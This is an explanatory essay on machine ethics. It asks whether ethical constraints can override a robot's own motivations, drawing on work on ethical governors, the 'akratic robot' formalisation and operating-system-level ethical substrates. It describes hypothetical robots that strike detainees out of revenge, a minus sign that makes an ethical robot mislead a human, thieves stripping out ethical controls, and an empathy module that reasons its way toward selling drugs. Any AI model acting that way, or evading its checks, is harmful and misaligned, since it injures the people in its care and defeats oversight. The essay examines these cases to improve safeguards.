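# Can ethical constraints reliably override a robot's own motivations?

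## What does it mean for an ethical constraint to override a robot's motivation?

Machine ethics is the branch of AI and robotics concerned with making machines follow moral or legal rules when they choose what to do. A *motivation* is any internal state that pushes a robot toward an action, such as a goal of delivering a package, a drive to keep its battery charged, or a simulated desire. It need not involve feeling. An *ethical constraint* is a rule that forbids or requires an action, however strongly the robot's goals favour something else. The constraint *overrides* the motivation when the two conflict and the constraint determines what the robot does.

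Researchers have proposed several control architectures to guarantee that ethical constraints override a robot's motivations. A control architecture is the arrangement of software parts that turns a robot's sensor readings and goals into movements. Whether any of them can guarantee this depends a good deal on which part proposes an action, which part picks one, and which part comes last before the motors.

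### Layers, and where a check can go

Until about 1985, most roboticists built control software as a pipeline. Sensor readings fed a model of the world, a planner turned the model and a goal into a plan, and an execution system carried the plan out. Gat (1998) explains in *On Three-Layer Architectures* why this worked badly on real machines. Planning was slow, so the world could change before the plan was ready. If one step went wrong, the robot carried out the rest of the plan in the wrong place, and a researcher often had to run after it to hit the emergency stop.

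At least three groups then arrived more or less independently at much the same fix, dividing the software into layers by speed and by what each layer stores. The bottom layer, which Gat calls the controller, connects sensors to motors in fast loops, such as following a wall or stopping short of a box, and stores almost nothing. Above it, a sequencer chooses which loops to run and keeps a record of the past. The top layer, the deliberator, predicts and plans more slowly. All three layers run at the same time, so the active loops may change several times before the deliberator finishes.

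Goals usually originate in the top layer of a robot's software. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes a humanoid robot whose top layer generates goals ("deliver package"), while the layers below turn goals into tasks and tasks into limb movements. But the bottom layer can also serve a goal of its own, even one nobody wrote down, as when a control loop stops the wheels before a collision.

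Several parts of a robot's software may propose different actions for the same arm at once. Action selection determines which proposal reaches the actuators, meaning the motors and grippers. In Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture of 1986, one module did this by replacing the value on another module's wire. Gat quotes two engineers who tried to build with it and complained that a low-level behaviour sometimes should have overridden a high-level one. Placing an ethical module at the top of a diagram therefore does little to show that it overrides the others. That depends on whether any other module can still write to the motors after it.

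Designers have tried putting the check in several places. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposed an *ethical governor* between the robot's decision and its actuators. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes the governor as evaluating a plan before the robot carries it out. Researchers are still developing the idea, and *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) proposes a governor for robots that handle objects, which combines symbolic rules with a learned estimate of risk.

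In *Think and Do the Right Thing*, Scheutz and Malle put the ethical check inside action selection. Their robot's Action Manager, which runs scripted sequences of actions, receives a set of impermissible actions along with each script. Before every action, it checks whether that action is in the set. If so, it searches for a permitted substitute and may ask the planner for a new plan. If it finds none, the script normally fails. The designer can also list impermissible *states*, which is more convenient but much harder to enforce, because the software must work out whether a goal implies a forbidden state, and that reasoning may never finish.

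A third arrangement leaves the existing controller unchanged and adds a layer next to it. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes an Ethical Layer that runs about once a second. It generates a few candidate behaviours, predicts where each would leave the robot and the human, scores those outcomes against its rules, and can replace the robot's current behaviour.

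An ethical check can miss violations wherever it sits in the robot's control system. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs imagines a robot whose only rule is never to knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. The robot refuses a direct order to knock down someone else's tower. But when the operator steers it in front of the tower with simple movement commands and tells it to go straight, it drives through the cans, because its software checks orders against the rule and cannot work out what "go straight" would do. A check at the motors would catch every movement, but it receives only joint angles and speeds, which are not enough to distinguish a blow from a rescue. A check can also be too slow. If it runs once a second, it cannot stop a reflex that is over in half a second.

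### Revenge and self-preservation without feelings

A robot that nobody would call emotional is a clearer first example than a vengeful one. Gat describes Alfred, a cylindrical robot a foot across, from a 1993 contest. One safety routine ran at all times. If the current in the drive motors indicated a collision while Alfred was moving forward, it backed up slowly for a few seconds, which relieved the mechanical stress on its drive. Alfred slowed down immediately near any obstacle and could speed up again only after a run of clear readings.

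Self-preservation here means only that a stored condition, in this case a record of a recent collision, raises the priority the robot gives to avoiding damage.

*Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, a set of lecture slides by Bringsjord and Giancola (2019), reprints the case of Robert, a small humanoid robot who wants revenge. Enemy machines called sparkbots once drove into Robert and toppled him, which left him with a standing desire to destroy any sparkbot he can. The strength of the desire is graded from 1 (slight) to 5 (irresistible). Robert's orders are only to detain sparkbots. In the formal version, the desire is a statement among the robot's stored facts and rules, and the text describes its notion of one state overriding another as "purely mechanical".

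Under Gat's rules, any memory kept in the bottom layer, apart from that used to filter sensor data, should expire after a fixed short time, as Alfred's memory of a collision did. A grudge would therefore have to be stored in the sequencer or higher. This helps a little, because a slower layer gives a check more time to act, but the grudge may have an innocent label. Few engineers would write a revenge routine on purpose, but they could create one by accident in a self-defence module whose threat rating for a known attacker never decays.

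### One decision cycle, with and without the check

Suppose a guard robot similar to Robert is holding a man who damaged its left arm the day before. It can strike him, restrain him, or call a human guard. Its self-defence module has stored the incident and a retaliation level of 4 out of 5. Its detention module must keep him in the room. The priorities below are invented and, for simplicity, the robot takes the action with the highest priority.

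Without an ethical check, the robot strikes the man even though every component works as programmed. The cameras detect that he has shifted on his bench, and the recognition software matches his face to the stored incident. The detention module proposes *restrain* with priority 3, because he moved, and *call a human* with priority 2. The self-defence module proposes *strike* with priority 4, its retaliation level. Action selection picks the action with the highest number, so the arm swings while the fast low-level loops keep the robot on its feet.

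A check can now be added between the proposals and the selection, with one constraint, that the robot must never strike a detainee who is not attacking anyone. The robot senses the same things and produces the same three proposals, but the check compares each with the constraint and deletes *strike*. Of the two that remain, *restrain* has the higher priority, so the robot takes hold of the man's arm. This is an override because the constraint ruled out the action that the robot's motivation favoured.

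The retaliation level is still 4 afterwards. Nothing in the check lowered it, so the self-defence module proposes *strike* again on the next cycle, and the check has to delete it again. At one cycle a second that makes 3,600 deletions an hour. If the check missed one proposal in a thousand at random, the chance of a blow within the hour would be about 97%. (Software seldom fails at random. It tends to fail every time on the same odd input, which can be worse or better depending on who finds the input first.)

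If the retaliation level had instead been 1, *Restrain* would have won with or without the check, and an observer would have seen the same good behavior either way. Good behavior is therefore weak evidence of an override. For stronger evidence, a tester has to set up a case in which the forbidden action would win without the check.

Researchers also use "override" for the opposite event. Bringsjord and Giancola's slides define akrasia as acting on a desire that overrides one's own belief about what one ought to do. Scheutz and Malle write of an "action override" when a robot performs an impermissible action because refraining would be morally worse. Their example is a care robot whose patient is in severe pain while the supervisor who must approve any medication cannot be reached. That robot faces a conflict between two duties, with no selfish drive involved, whereas the guard robot has one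 duty and a motivation against it.

### Three meanings of "reliably"

An engineer who calls the guard robot's constraint reliable could mean that it holds however strong the motivation becomes. In the cycle above, raising the retaliation level from 4 to 5, or even to 500, would not let *strike* through, because the check deletes the action regardless of its priority. If the designer had instead subtracted a penalty from the priority of *strike*, a high enough priority would have outweighed the penalty. Taken literally, the top grade of Robert's scale rules out any successful constraint in advance, which is a reason to be wary of letting such a number influence the final decision.

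The engineer could also mean that the constraint holds across situations, including those the robot misperceives. Suppose the man on the bench scratches his ear and the vision software reports a raised fist. The constraint protects only detainees who are not attacking, so it no longer applies. Briggs argues that even a perfect ethical reasoner fails when its inputs are wrong, and he shows how easily a person can make them wrong. His operator tells the soda-can robot that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green, and the robot accepts this and knocks the tower down. A better version relies on its own sensors, so the operator instead claims that the owner has given him the tower. The next version rejects everything said by an operator who has once given an unethical order, which makes it useless to honest people who forgot which tower was which.

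Rules can also miss a case even when the robot perceives everything correctly. Nallur notes that the designer of a rule-based system must decide in advance which rules to include, and so covers only the situations they anticipated. The guard robot's constraint mentions only striking, so it allows a full-force grip on a damaged wrist, which counts as *restrain*. It also allows a grip that is gentle each time but repeated every ten minutes all night. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) criticises governors and similar designs in general for judging only individual actions or short plans, because harm can build up over a longer course of behaviour.

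The remaining meaning is that the constraint survives changes to the robot's software. Vanderelst and Winfield tested this in about the most direct way possible, by editing the ethical part itself. Two Nao robots played a guessing game with two buttons, one right and one wrong. One robot stood in for a human who did not know the answer, and the other was an assistant that did. For every possible action *n* the assistant's software computed how desirable the predicted result was for the human, $q_{n,h}$, and for itself, $q_{n,e}$. A single line then set the total score:

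- ethical robot: $q_n = q_{n,h}$
- egoistic robot: $q_n = q_{n,e}$
- aggressive robot: $q_n = -q_{n,h}$

With the first version of the line, the assistant waved the human away from the wrong button. With the second, the assistant went to the right button for its own reward, whatever the human did. With the minus sign, if the human was already heading for the right button, the assistant pointed them toward the wrong one. Everything else, including prediction and timing, stayed the same. Nallur similarly notes that in a later robot by Vanderelst and Winfield, a typing error that still counts as valid code could completely reverse the robot's priorities.

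An update can also add a new module without changing the ethical code. Robert began as a rescue robot with a self-defence module, and his handlers later installed a second module for managing detainees. Each module seemed harmless by itself. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, argue that ethical control will be "dangerously brittle" at best unless engineers build it into the operating system, where a new module could not bypass it. This guards against careless installers but offers less protection against someone with access who wants to reverse the ethical code. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering cannot stop such people and that legislation has to.

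### Three robots that strike

Suppose the detainee has a broken wrist in the morning, and footage shows the robot hitting him. We cannot identify the fault from the footage alone.

Perhaps the robot had no rule about prisoners because it started in rescue work and nobody expected it to hold any. In that case, someone has to write the missing rule.

The robot may have had the rule and misapplied it. The log contains the constraint next to a high-confidence detection of a raised fist, but there was no raised fist. Better perception or a second sensor might have helped the man, but more rules would not have.

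The log could also show that the robot identified the man correctly, saw that he was sitting still, concluded that striking him was forbidden, and then sent the strike command to the arm. In that case the rule and the perception are fine, and the fault lies somewhere between the verdict and the motors. *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof* (Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a man who knows he ought not to drink himself unconscious, earnestly wants not to, and in good company does it anyway. But the cause need not be a desire. *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots* (Bello, Licato and Bringsjord, 2015) simulates a robot that has a duty to help a wounded comrade and forms the intention to do so, but a virus has taken over the machinery that turns its intentions into movements. Its log would look much like the guard robot's, even though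 no grudge caused its failure to help.

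## How can a robot that knows its duty still act on revenge?

In 2014 Bringsjord and colleagues tried to define exactly what it would mean for a robot to work out that it must not strike a prisoner and then strike him. Such a failure sounds odd because a program does what its code makes it do. Their motivating case is a military robot that knows it ought not to torture or execute prisoners in revenge and wants to hold its fire, but shoots anyway.

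The guard robot with no ethical check strikes because its self-defence module has the highest number. Nothing in its software represents what it ought to do, so it could not act against its known duty unless an engineer first gave it a stored statement of that duty.

### The eight conditions

The paper's definition, which it calls Augustinian after Augustine of Hippo, involves a forbidden action $\alpha_f$ and an obligatory action $\alpha_o$. For the guard robot, $\alpha_f$ is striking the man who damaged its arm, and $\alpha_o$ is continuing to hold him without hurting him. Bringsjord and Giancola reprint the conditions, and an action is akratic only if all eight hold:

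1. The agent believes it ought to do $\alpha_o$. The guard robot has stored, as a belief about itself, that it ought to hold the man without harm.
2. The agent desires to do $\alpha_f$. The retaliation entry in the self-defence module counts as this desire.
3. Doing $\alpha_f$ entails not doing $\alpha_o$. A robot that strikes the man at noon is not holding him harmlessly at noon.
4. The agent knows that doing $\alpha_f$ entails not doing $\alpha_o$. The robot's own reasoning includes the fact that a blow is a harm.
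5. At the time of the forbidden action, the desire overrides the belief. The robot goes with the grudge.
6. The agent does $\alpha_f$. The arm swings.
7. The action results from the desire. A short circuit in the shoulder motor would not count.
8. At some later time the agent believes it ought to have done $\alpha_o$. Ten minutes afterwards, the robot's reasoner concludes that it should have gone on holding him.

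Conditions 4 and 7 do the most to exclude other kinds of failure. A robot that classifies a hard shove as a way of holding someone is merely ignorant, so it fails condition 4. The robot that a virus forces to attack its wounded comrade fails condition 7 because none of its own desires caused the attack.

Condition 8, which the slides label "Regret", in quotation marks, is an odd requirement for a machine. Under it, a robot that someone switches off right after the blow doesn't count as akratic. When Thero (2024), a co-author of the 2014 paper, restated the conditions, he moved regret to a footnote as a possible addition. Regret doesn't change the harm to the man's wrist, but it could help an investigator. A robot that later concludes it should have held back probably has a working ethical reasoner, so the fault is more likely to lie between the reasoner and the motors.

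### Belief, desire and duty as formulas

The paper translates the conditions into DCEC*, the deontic (duty-related) cognitive event calculus, a formal logic for what agents believe, know, desire, intend and ought to do over time. Five of its operators are relevant here.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $B(a, t, \varphi)$ | At time $t$, agent $a$ believes $\varphi$ |
| $K(a, t, \varphi)$ | At time $t$, agent $a$ knows $\varphi$ |
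| $D(a, t, holds(f, t'))$ | At time $t$, agent $a$ wants fact $f$ to hold at $t'$ |
| $I(a, t, happens(action(a^*, \alpha), t'))$ | At time $t$, agent $a$ intends to do $\alpha$ at $t'$ |
| $O(a, t, \varphi, happens(action(a^*, \alpha), t'))$ | At time $t$, if $\varphi$ holds, agent $a$ ought to do $\alpha$ at $t'$ |

The operators nest. For a guard robot $g$ and a man $m$, condition 1 becomes

$$B(g, t, O(g^*, t, detainee(m), happens(action(g^*, hold(m)), t)))$$

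In words, the robot believes that it ought to hold the man if he is a detainee. The obligation operator takes the circumstances as an input because, as *Learning Ex Nihilo* (2019) notes, an "ought" without them is well known to produce contradictions in standard deontic logic.

The asterisk marks a thought that an agent has about itself *as itself*. Bello and colleagues explain it with a story by the philosopher John Perry, who followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, thinking that some shopper was making a mess. He had no reason to do anything about it until he realised that the torn bag was in his own cart. A guard robot could likewise believe that Unit 7 ought not to strike detainees but not realise that it is Unit 7. It would then fail condition 1 and be dangerous for a different reason.

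DCEC* is built on the event calculus, an older logic of change in which a fact made true by one event stays true until another event ends it. This means a robot can hold a grudge. Once the robot has stored that the man injured it, that fact will still hold next week unless a programmer has defined some event, such as an apology, that ends it.

Engineers had long used other logics for belief, desire and intention. Bello and colleagues point out that those logics do not include obligation, so condition 1 could not be written in them. They also usually define belief in terms of sets of possible worlds, whereas DCEC* relies on what the robot can prove from its stored statements, in steps a person can follow.

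### Harmless modules, akratic robot

The formal definition treats a robot as a fixed base, the *robotic substrate*, with modules on top. Nobody can remove or modify the substrate, whereas engineers may add and remove modules throughout the robot's life. The substrate has a knowledge base $KB_{rs}$, meaning a set of formulas that represents it, and each module $m_i$ has its own, $KB_{m_i}$. The robot is akratic if and only if formal versions of the eight conditions, $D_1$ to $D_8$, follow from all the knowledge bases together:

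$$KB_{rs} \cup KB_{m_1} \cup \dots \cup KB_{m_n} \vdash D_1, \dots, D_8$$

The symbol $\vdash$ means "proves". Most of the formulas follow the informal conditions closely, but conditions 5 and 7 change a good deal in translation. Condition 5, the override, turns into a statement about intentions. Without its time stamps it is

$$D_5:\quad I(\alpha_f) \wedge \neg I(\alpha_o)$$

so the robot intends the forbidden action and does not intend the obligatory one.

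Condition 7, that the action results from the desire, turns into a deletion test on a set $\Gamma$ of the robot's statements:

$$\Gamma \cup \{D(\alpha_f)\} \vdash happens(\alpha_f) \qquad\qquad \Gamma \setminus \{D(\alpha_f)\} \nvdash happens(\alpha_f)$$

The logic proves that the blow happens when the desire is included, but not when it is removed. An engineer might run a similar test on real software by removing the grudge and running the robot again. But suppose the robot has a second sufficient reason to strike, such as a bug that treats red shirts as targets, and the man is wearing one. Removing the grudge then changes nothing, so the action fails the test, although the grudge alone would have been enough. A checker that applied this definition could also run forever on an akratic robot, because no program can establish in every case that a set of first-order formulas does *not* prove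 something.

The paper's most useful idea is to test all the knowledge bases together. The handlers of Robert, a robot with a grudge against sparkbots, added a detainee module alongside his self-defence module because someone had supposedly shown it to be free of problems. But a conclusion can be provable from two modules together even if it isn't provable from either alone.

For example, suppose the self-defence module contains the rule *if something has injured me and is within reach, I want to disable it, and I do so*. At a rescue site this is crude but defensible, since a machine that has just rammed the robot and is still next to it may well ram it again. Suppose the detainee module contains the rules *keep every detainee within reach* and *never harm a detainee*. On its own, the self-defence module cannot satisfy condition 1, because it contains no duty toward detainees, and the detainee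 module cannot satisfy condition 2, because it contains no desire to harm anyone. Once both are installed, the detainee module keeps detainees who injured the robot in the past within reach, so the self-defence rule applies to them.

Adding the duty does not disable that rule either, because in ordinary deduction a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. If the robot's statements already imply that it will strike, they still imply it after we add a statement that striking is wrong.

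The paper does not require modules to use logic internally. It argues that a module could be a neural network, since first-order theorem proving can simulate any computation. This is true but would not help an inspector much, because the formulas would describe multiplications and additions, and none would state that the robot wants to strike. To prove anything about the robot's desires, someone would first have to interpret the network, and the proof would be only as reliable as that interpretation.

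### Robert in two sequences

Robert can take revenge only by overriding a direct order, so his case separates revenge from duty. The two sometimes coincide. If a soldier who hates an enemy has clearance to kill him, for example, nobody can tell from the shot whether he acted out of revenge or duty.

In the first sequence of the demonstration, Robert finds a sparkbot, immobilises it and holds it, as ordered. A desire for revenge then overcomes him. Although he proves to himself that he ought not to destroy the prisoner, he destroys it. In the second sequence, he has the same desire but resists it. The paper attributes this to a layered ethical framework, connected at the level of his operating system, that now controls him.

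That framework is a stack of four reasoning systems, each slower and more powerful than the one below it. The bottom one does fast, shallow processing, using an approach taken from the software behind Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system. If it flags a situation as needing ethical deliberation, it passes the case up to a second system, which looks for a similar past decision. If that search gives no confident answer, the third system, DCEC*, takes over. The fourth adds conditional logic, which lets the robot consider questions such as what would have happened if it had been more empathetic. This design saves time, but it relies heavily on the least intelligent system to recognize when ethical reasoning is needed. If that system misclassifies a revenge attack as routine handling of a detainee, the more careful systems above it never run.

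The demonstration tests obedience at least as much as ethics, because Robert's duty in this story comes from an order. If his commander had told him to destroy every sparkbot he met, the same blow would have satisfied both his desire and his instructions, and it would have been akratic only if some other stored duty forbade it.

The result reported as proved by computer is the verdict in the first sequence, that Robert ought not to destroy his prisoner. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), from the same laboratory, cites the 2014 work as an example of formalising and automating reasoning about akrasia. But in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (2019), Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler wrote that logics for ethics need new approaches to proof automation, and they sketched an algorithm that would help with some aspects of it. So it seems unlikely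 that a robot in 2014 could have relied on such proofs in whatever situation it met.

### Did the demonstration find the failure or assume it?

The text reprinted by Bringsjord and Giancola mostly assumes that a robot that knows its duty can still act on revenge. Its answer to whether sparkbots can topple a Nao robot by driving into it is "Assume so". It also assumes Robert's grudge. The grudge has five grades of strength, but none of the eight formulas in the definition includes them, so a slight desire satisfies condition 2 as well as an irresistible one does.

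The paper calls condition 5 "humbling". It says that in people the moment of defeat usually comes with a surge of raw emotion that seems hopeless to capture in mathematics, so for robots it settles for a mechanical notion of overriding. One would expect a mechanical notion to include a mechanism, but $D_5$ contains only the outcome, that the robot intends one thing and not the other. Thero seems to see this gap too, since he writes that we are left wondering why an agent would fail to follow through on a belief she honestly holds.

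The paper's own rules of inference make the gap harder to fill, because they nearly rule out akrasia. Under one rule, if a robot believes that some circumstance holds, believes that it ought to do an action in that circumstance, and really ought to do it, then the robot knows that it intends the action. Under another rule, whatever a robot knows is true. So if the guard robot believes that the man is a detainee, and rightly believes that it ought to hold detainees without harm, then it intends to hold him without harm. But $D_5$ requires that it does *not* intend this, which is a contradiction.

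There are ways out. Condition 1 asks only for a belief, so the contradiction disappears if the robot is wrong about its duty, or if its knowledge bases contain the belief but do not imply the duty itself. The time stamps may help too. The formal version dates the belief to the moment of reasoning and the intention to the moment of action, and the belief could lapse in between. Yet condition 5 says that the desire overrides the belief at the moment of the blow, so the belief ought still to be there. The military robot in the paper's abstract is in more trouble than Robert, because it *knows* its duty, and whatever it knows is true. The laboratory has used several dialects of the calculus, and one without this rule would avoid the problem. (A year later Bello and colleagues ran into a related contradiction, when the reasoning about their hijacked robot credited it with intending both to help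 and to harm its comrade.)

The rule has respected precedents in philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, the moral philosopher R. M. Hare held, as Socrates had, that nobody can do one thing while genuinely and fully believing that he ought to do another. On this view, a person who strikes a prisoner never fully believed that he ought not to. Finding the formula for a duty in a robot's memory doesn't settle whether the robot believes it. A formula that never affects the motors is a weak sort of belief, and a follower of Hare could say that Robert had merely stored a sentence. For an engineer, the practical question is whether anything in the robot reads the duty before the arm moves.

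The demonstration is still useful even though it assumes the failure, just as a crash test assumes the crash. One worked case, however contrived, is enough to show that modules can pass inspection separately and still make a vengeful robot together. This counts against any safety process that approves modules one at a time. The case doesn't show how often such combinations would occur in practice, which depends on how real engineers write self-defence modules.

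The comparison between the two sequences is also the right one, because the robot chooses the forbidden action without the framework but not with it. The comparison's weakness is that the people who built the framework also chose the desire it had to stop. It would be a discovery if someone installed two modules that separate teams had written for real work and found that together they proved a desire neither team had written down.

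### Akrasia without feelings

Bringsjord and colleagues do not believe that a robot could really suffer from akrasia, or weakness of will. They think only persons can, because only persons have subjective awareness, and robots cannot be persons. For the same reason, they consider robots immune to lust, greed and sloth. But a badly engineered robot could have a purely "intellectual" akrasia, a term they take from the philosopher John Pollock. Its beliefs, desires and actions would be related in the same way as a weak-willed person's, but it would have no subjective experience of that state.

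The authors invite readers who think machines could be conscious to treat this as an assumption. Little in the engineering depends on it. No formula from $D_1$ to $D_8$ mentions a feeling, and a robot with no inner life would hurt a detainee just as badly. The paper is not entirely consistent with its own view, though, since it describes Robert in the first sequence as "feeling a deep desire for revenge". The authors also reported working on a mechanised desire for revenge that would fit the roboticist Matthias Scheutz's account of conscious experience, though they doubted that his account captures such experience.

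One advantage of the intellectual version is that an engineer can delete the robot's grudge if the module stores it as a formula, whereas a person cannot delete a grudge.

### When it is better to keep a belief one judges unjustified

In Robert's case, acting against his own judgment was plainly a malfunction. Agolli (2026) argues in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* that the matter is less simple for beliefs. An agent is *epistemically* akratic when it believes something while also believing that its evidence does not justify that belief, whether or not it does anything forbidden.

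In Agolli's example, an AI agent inspects a software library and concludes, by sound reasoning, that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but it points to no error, and in this case the warning is wrong. The part of the agent that judges its own work reasonably accepts the warning, but the agent still believes the function is vulnerable.

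The obvious remedy is a *veto*, a rule that withdraws any conclusion the agent's self-assessment rejects. The best argument for it is that always giving way is a better policy than never giving way if the self-assessment's warnings are usually right and the agent cannot tell the good ones from the bad. Giving way only to accurate warnings would be better still, but the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that people normally cannot do this, because they would have to be sensitive to errors they had failed to notice.

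Agolli replies that a machine might manage it, at least in part. An artificial agent may decide which conclusions to keep partly from signs that the reasoning was sound, even though those signs never reach the part of the agent that assesses the conclusions. The agent as a whole can then be better at spotting bad warnings than its self-assessment is.

Suppose, as an invented example, that such an agent reaches 1,000 conclusions, of which 800 are sound. Its self-assessment rejects 180 of the 200 defective ones and, wrongly, 80 of the sound ones, so it is right 90% of the time. The agent keeps 70 of the rejected conclusions, 60 of them sound. A veto would discard those 60 to get rid of 10 bad ones. The assessment is right in only 14% of the cases where the agent disagrees with it, because those cases are not a random sample of its judgments. This agent therefore does better without a veto,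 even though it is akratic 70 times.

Agolli accepts that the argument fails if real agents lack such hidden signals, and treats whether they have them as an empirical question. There is also an old worry about *bootstrapping*, in which a reasoner uses the belief under suspicion to dismiss the suspicion. A guard robot with a grudge could easily do this. If told that it tends to overrate threats from people who have hurt it, it could reason that this man really is about to attack, so the warning must be wrong this time.

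Agolli's argument does not excuse Robert. The agent in the example keeps its belief because an internal process is good at telling sound reasoning from unsound. A desire for revenge does not detect anything, and following it would not have improved Robert's record in any set of cases. The right to keep a belief also does not include the right to act on it at once. Agolli would still allow a negative self-assessment to trigger further checks or delay an action, even when the agent has good grounds for keeping its conclusion. A guard robot that believes it sees a raised fist but doubts its eyesight could keep the belief and step back while it looks again.

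Agolli also warns against training an agent until its conclusions and self-assessments agree, because the agent can reach agreement by making either one worse. Similarly, an engineer who wanted only to rid Robert of akrasia could delete his belief that he ought to spare prisoners. Condition 1 would no longer hold, and Robert would destroy the sparkbot without inconsistency.

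## Must the constraint sit beneath every other module?

An engineer can delete Robert's belief that he ought to spare prisoners only if that belief is stored in software the engineer can change. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore want engineers to build ethical reasoning into the robot's operating system, the software that runs all its other programs and controls their access to the hardware. They call this part the *ethical substrate*. They argue for it with two stories and a small logical example, which needs some repair.

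### An empathy module and a stolen robot

In the first story, set in 2084, a company called Illium Health runs humanoid robots that care for dying patients. The robots have no logic-based ethical controls, which were expensive and disappeared after a financial collapse. Illium finds that its robots' lack of empathy makes patients die sooner and hurts profits, so it buys an empathy module called COLT from a start-up. The chief robotics officer sees no ethical or physical risk in COLT and quickly approves it.

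One of the robots with COLT looks after a historian in his forties who has leukaemia and at most three months to live. His six-year-old daughter will almost certainly end up on the streets. Among his things, the robot finds a television drama in which a chemistry teacher with terminal cancer makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family. COLT concludes that this is the right course in the historian's case too and instructs the robot to follow it.

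In the second story, every NATO military robot has excellent ethical controls, all installed above the operating system. A terrorist organisation steals one robot, removes the controls and uses the rest of the robot.

The paper then describes two possible futures. In Future 1, the operating system has only shallow safety rules, such as one that stops a robot from firing a loaded gun aimed at a person. COLT's plan to sell drugs breaks none of them. In Future 2, an ethical substrate must approve every action the robot plans, including those from modules installed later, so COLT's makers need no expertise in ethics.

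The *Ethical Substrate Requirement*, proposed to secure Future 2, would place an ethical substrate in the operating system of every robot, above the sensors and actuators and below "any higher-level cognitive system". The requirement would apply even if the higher-level system does its own ethical checking. Ideally, the substrate would also certify that no change to the robot's software, such as adding or updating a module, violates a minimal set of ethical conditions.

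The two stories involve different faults. COLT's plan gets through because it is never compared with everything else the robot knows and must not do. A checker above the operating system could make that comparison if it received every module's information, but it wouldn't stop the thieves, who succeed because they can remove the ethical code without damaging the rest of the robot. Moving the check into the operating system would make it harder to remove, but a check that looked at one module at a time would still miss the problem with COLT's plan at any level.

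### Obligatory, forbidden, optional

The authors state their example in *standard deontic logic* (SDL), which adds an "ought" operator to ordinary true-or-false logic. $Ob(p)$ means that $p$ is obligatory, and two other notions follow from it:

- forbidden: $Im(p) = Ob(\neg p)$
- optional: $Op(p) = \neg Ob(p) \wedge \neg Im(p)$

For a hospital robot, giving a patient the prescribed insulin might be obligatory, withholding it forbidden, and humming on the way optional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains that in standard deontic logic (SDL), every statement falls into exactly one of these three classes. A statement $p$ is obligatory, written $Ob(p)$, if it holds in every *acceptable* world, meaning every possible world in which nobody violates the obligations that hold in ours. SDL assumes that at least one such world always exists, so obligations cannot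 conflict.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's first theorem is $Ob(p) \Rightarrow \neg Ob(\neg p)$. They mistakenly read it as meaning that if something is obligatory, its negation is optional. On that reading, a robot that had to give a patient insulin would be free not to. The theorem establishes only that not-$p$ is not obligatory, which leaves it either optional or forbidden, and by their own definition it is forbidden.

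Their second theorem is that if $p \Rightarrow q$ is provable, then so is $Ob(p) \Rightarrow Ob(q)$. They describe this as $p$ "causing" $q$, but the theorem applies only when logic alone proves the conditional. Logic alone cannot prove that selling methamphetamine is illegal, because that is a fact about the law, so the theorem does not connect a duty about selling it with a duty about obeying the law.

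### From caring for a patient to breaking the law

In the example, each module's description lists the states that the module declares obligatory, optional and forbidden, and includes a knowledge base of what the module knows and can do. The robot has COLT and a general information-gathering module called GEN.

| Source | Statement | In words |
|---|---|---|
| COLT | $Ob(\text{take-care-of-needs})$ | The robot ought to take care of the patient's needs |
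| GEN | $\text{needs-money}$ | The patient needs money |
| GEN | $\neg\text{other-legal-activity}$ | The robot has no legal way to get money |
| Robot | $\text{take-care-of-needs}$ | The robot takes care of the patient's needs |
| Robot | $(\text{take-care-of-needs} \wedge \text{needs-money}) \Rightarrow \text{give-money}$ | If it does so and the patient needs money, it gives him money |
| Robot | $\text{give-money} \Rightarrow \text{have-money}$ | To give money, it must have money |
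| Robot | $\text{have-money} \Rightarrow (\text{sell-drug} \vee \text{other-legal-activity})$ | If it has money, it sold drugs or did something legal |
| Robot | $\text{sell-drug} \Rightarrow \text{illegal-act}$ | Selling drugs is illegal |
| Robot's prohibitions | $\text{illegal-act}$ | Illegal acts are forbidden |

The robot takes care of the patient's needs, and the patient needs money, so the robot gives him some. The robot must first have money to give, and GEN rules out a legal source, so it must sell drugs, which is illegal.

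Checking in Future 1 is *local*, meaning that the checker looks for a contradiction in the robot's knowledge base combined with one module's description. COLT passes because its description doesn't mention that the patient needs money, and GEN passes because it declares no duties or prohibitions that anything could contradict. The authors acknowledge that a method Bringsjord helped publish in 2006 checked modules this way.

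Future 2 uses a *global* check, which adds the robot's own duties and prohibitions, $R$, and the descriptions $M$ of all the modules at once:

$$KB_{Robot} \cup R \cup M_{COLT} \cup M_{GEN} \vdash \bot$$

The symbol $\bot$ stands for a contradiction. SNARK, an automated theorem prover, found one in the example.

As printed, the example doesn't quite show what it is meant to show. The robot's own knowledge base already includes the statement that the robot takes care of the patient's needs, so that knowledge base and GEN are enough to prove the illegal act without COLT. GEN passes the local check only because that check leaves out the robot's prohibition. If the check included it, GEN would fail by itself, and comparing modules would be unnecessary.

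Moving that statement into COLT's description fixes this, and is reasonable because COLT makes the robot attend to the patient's needs. COLT and GEN then each pass when checked alone, even if the check includes the prohibition, but they fail when checked together. So the argument for a global check still holds.

### A broken rule is not a contradiction

In SDL, illegal acts can be forbidden even though the robot commits one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* calls $Ob(p) \wedge \neg p$ the standard violation condition, meaning that something ought to be so and isn't. A logic of duty has to allow this, or it couldn't describe wrongdoing, including Robert's. The reasoning that ends in $\text{illegal-act}$ therefore doesn't contradict $Im(\text{illegal-act})$, and a theorem prover needs another premise to report a problem.

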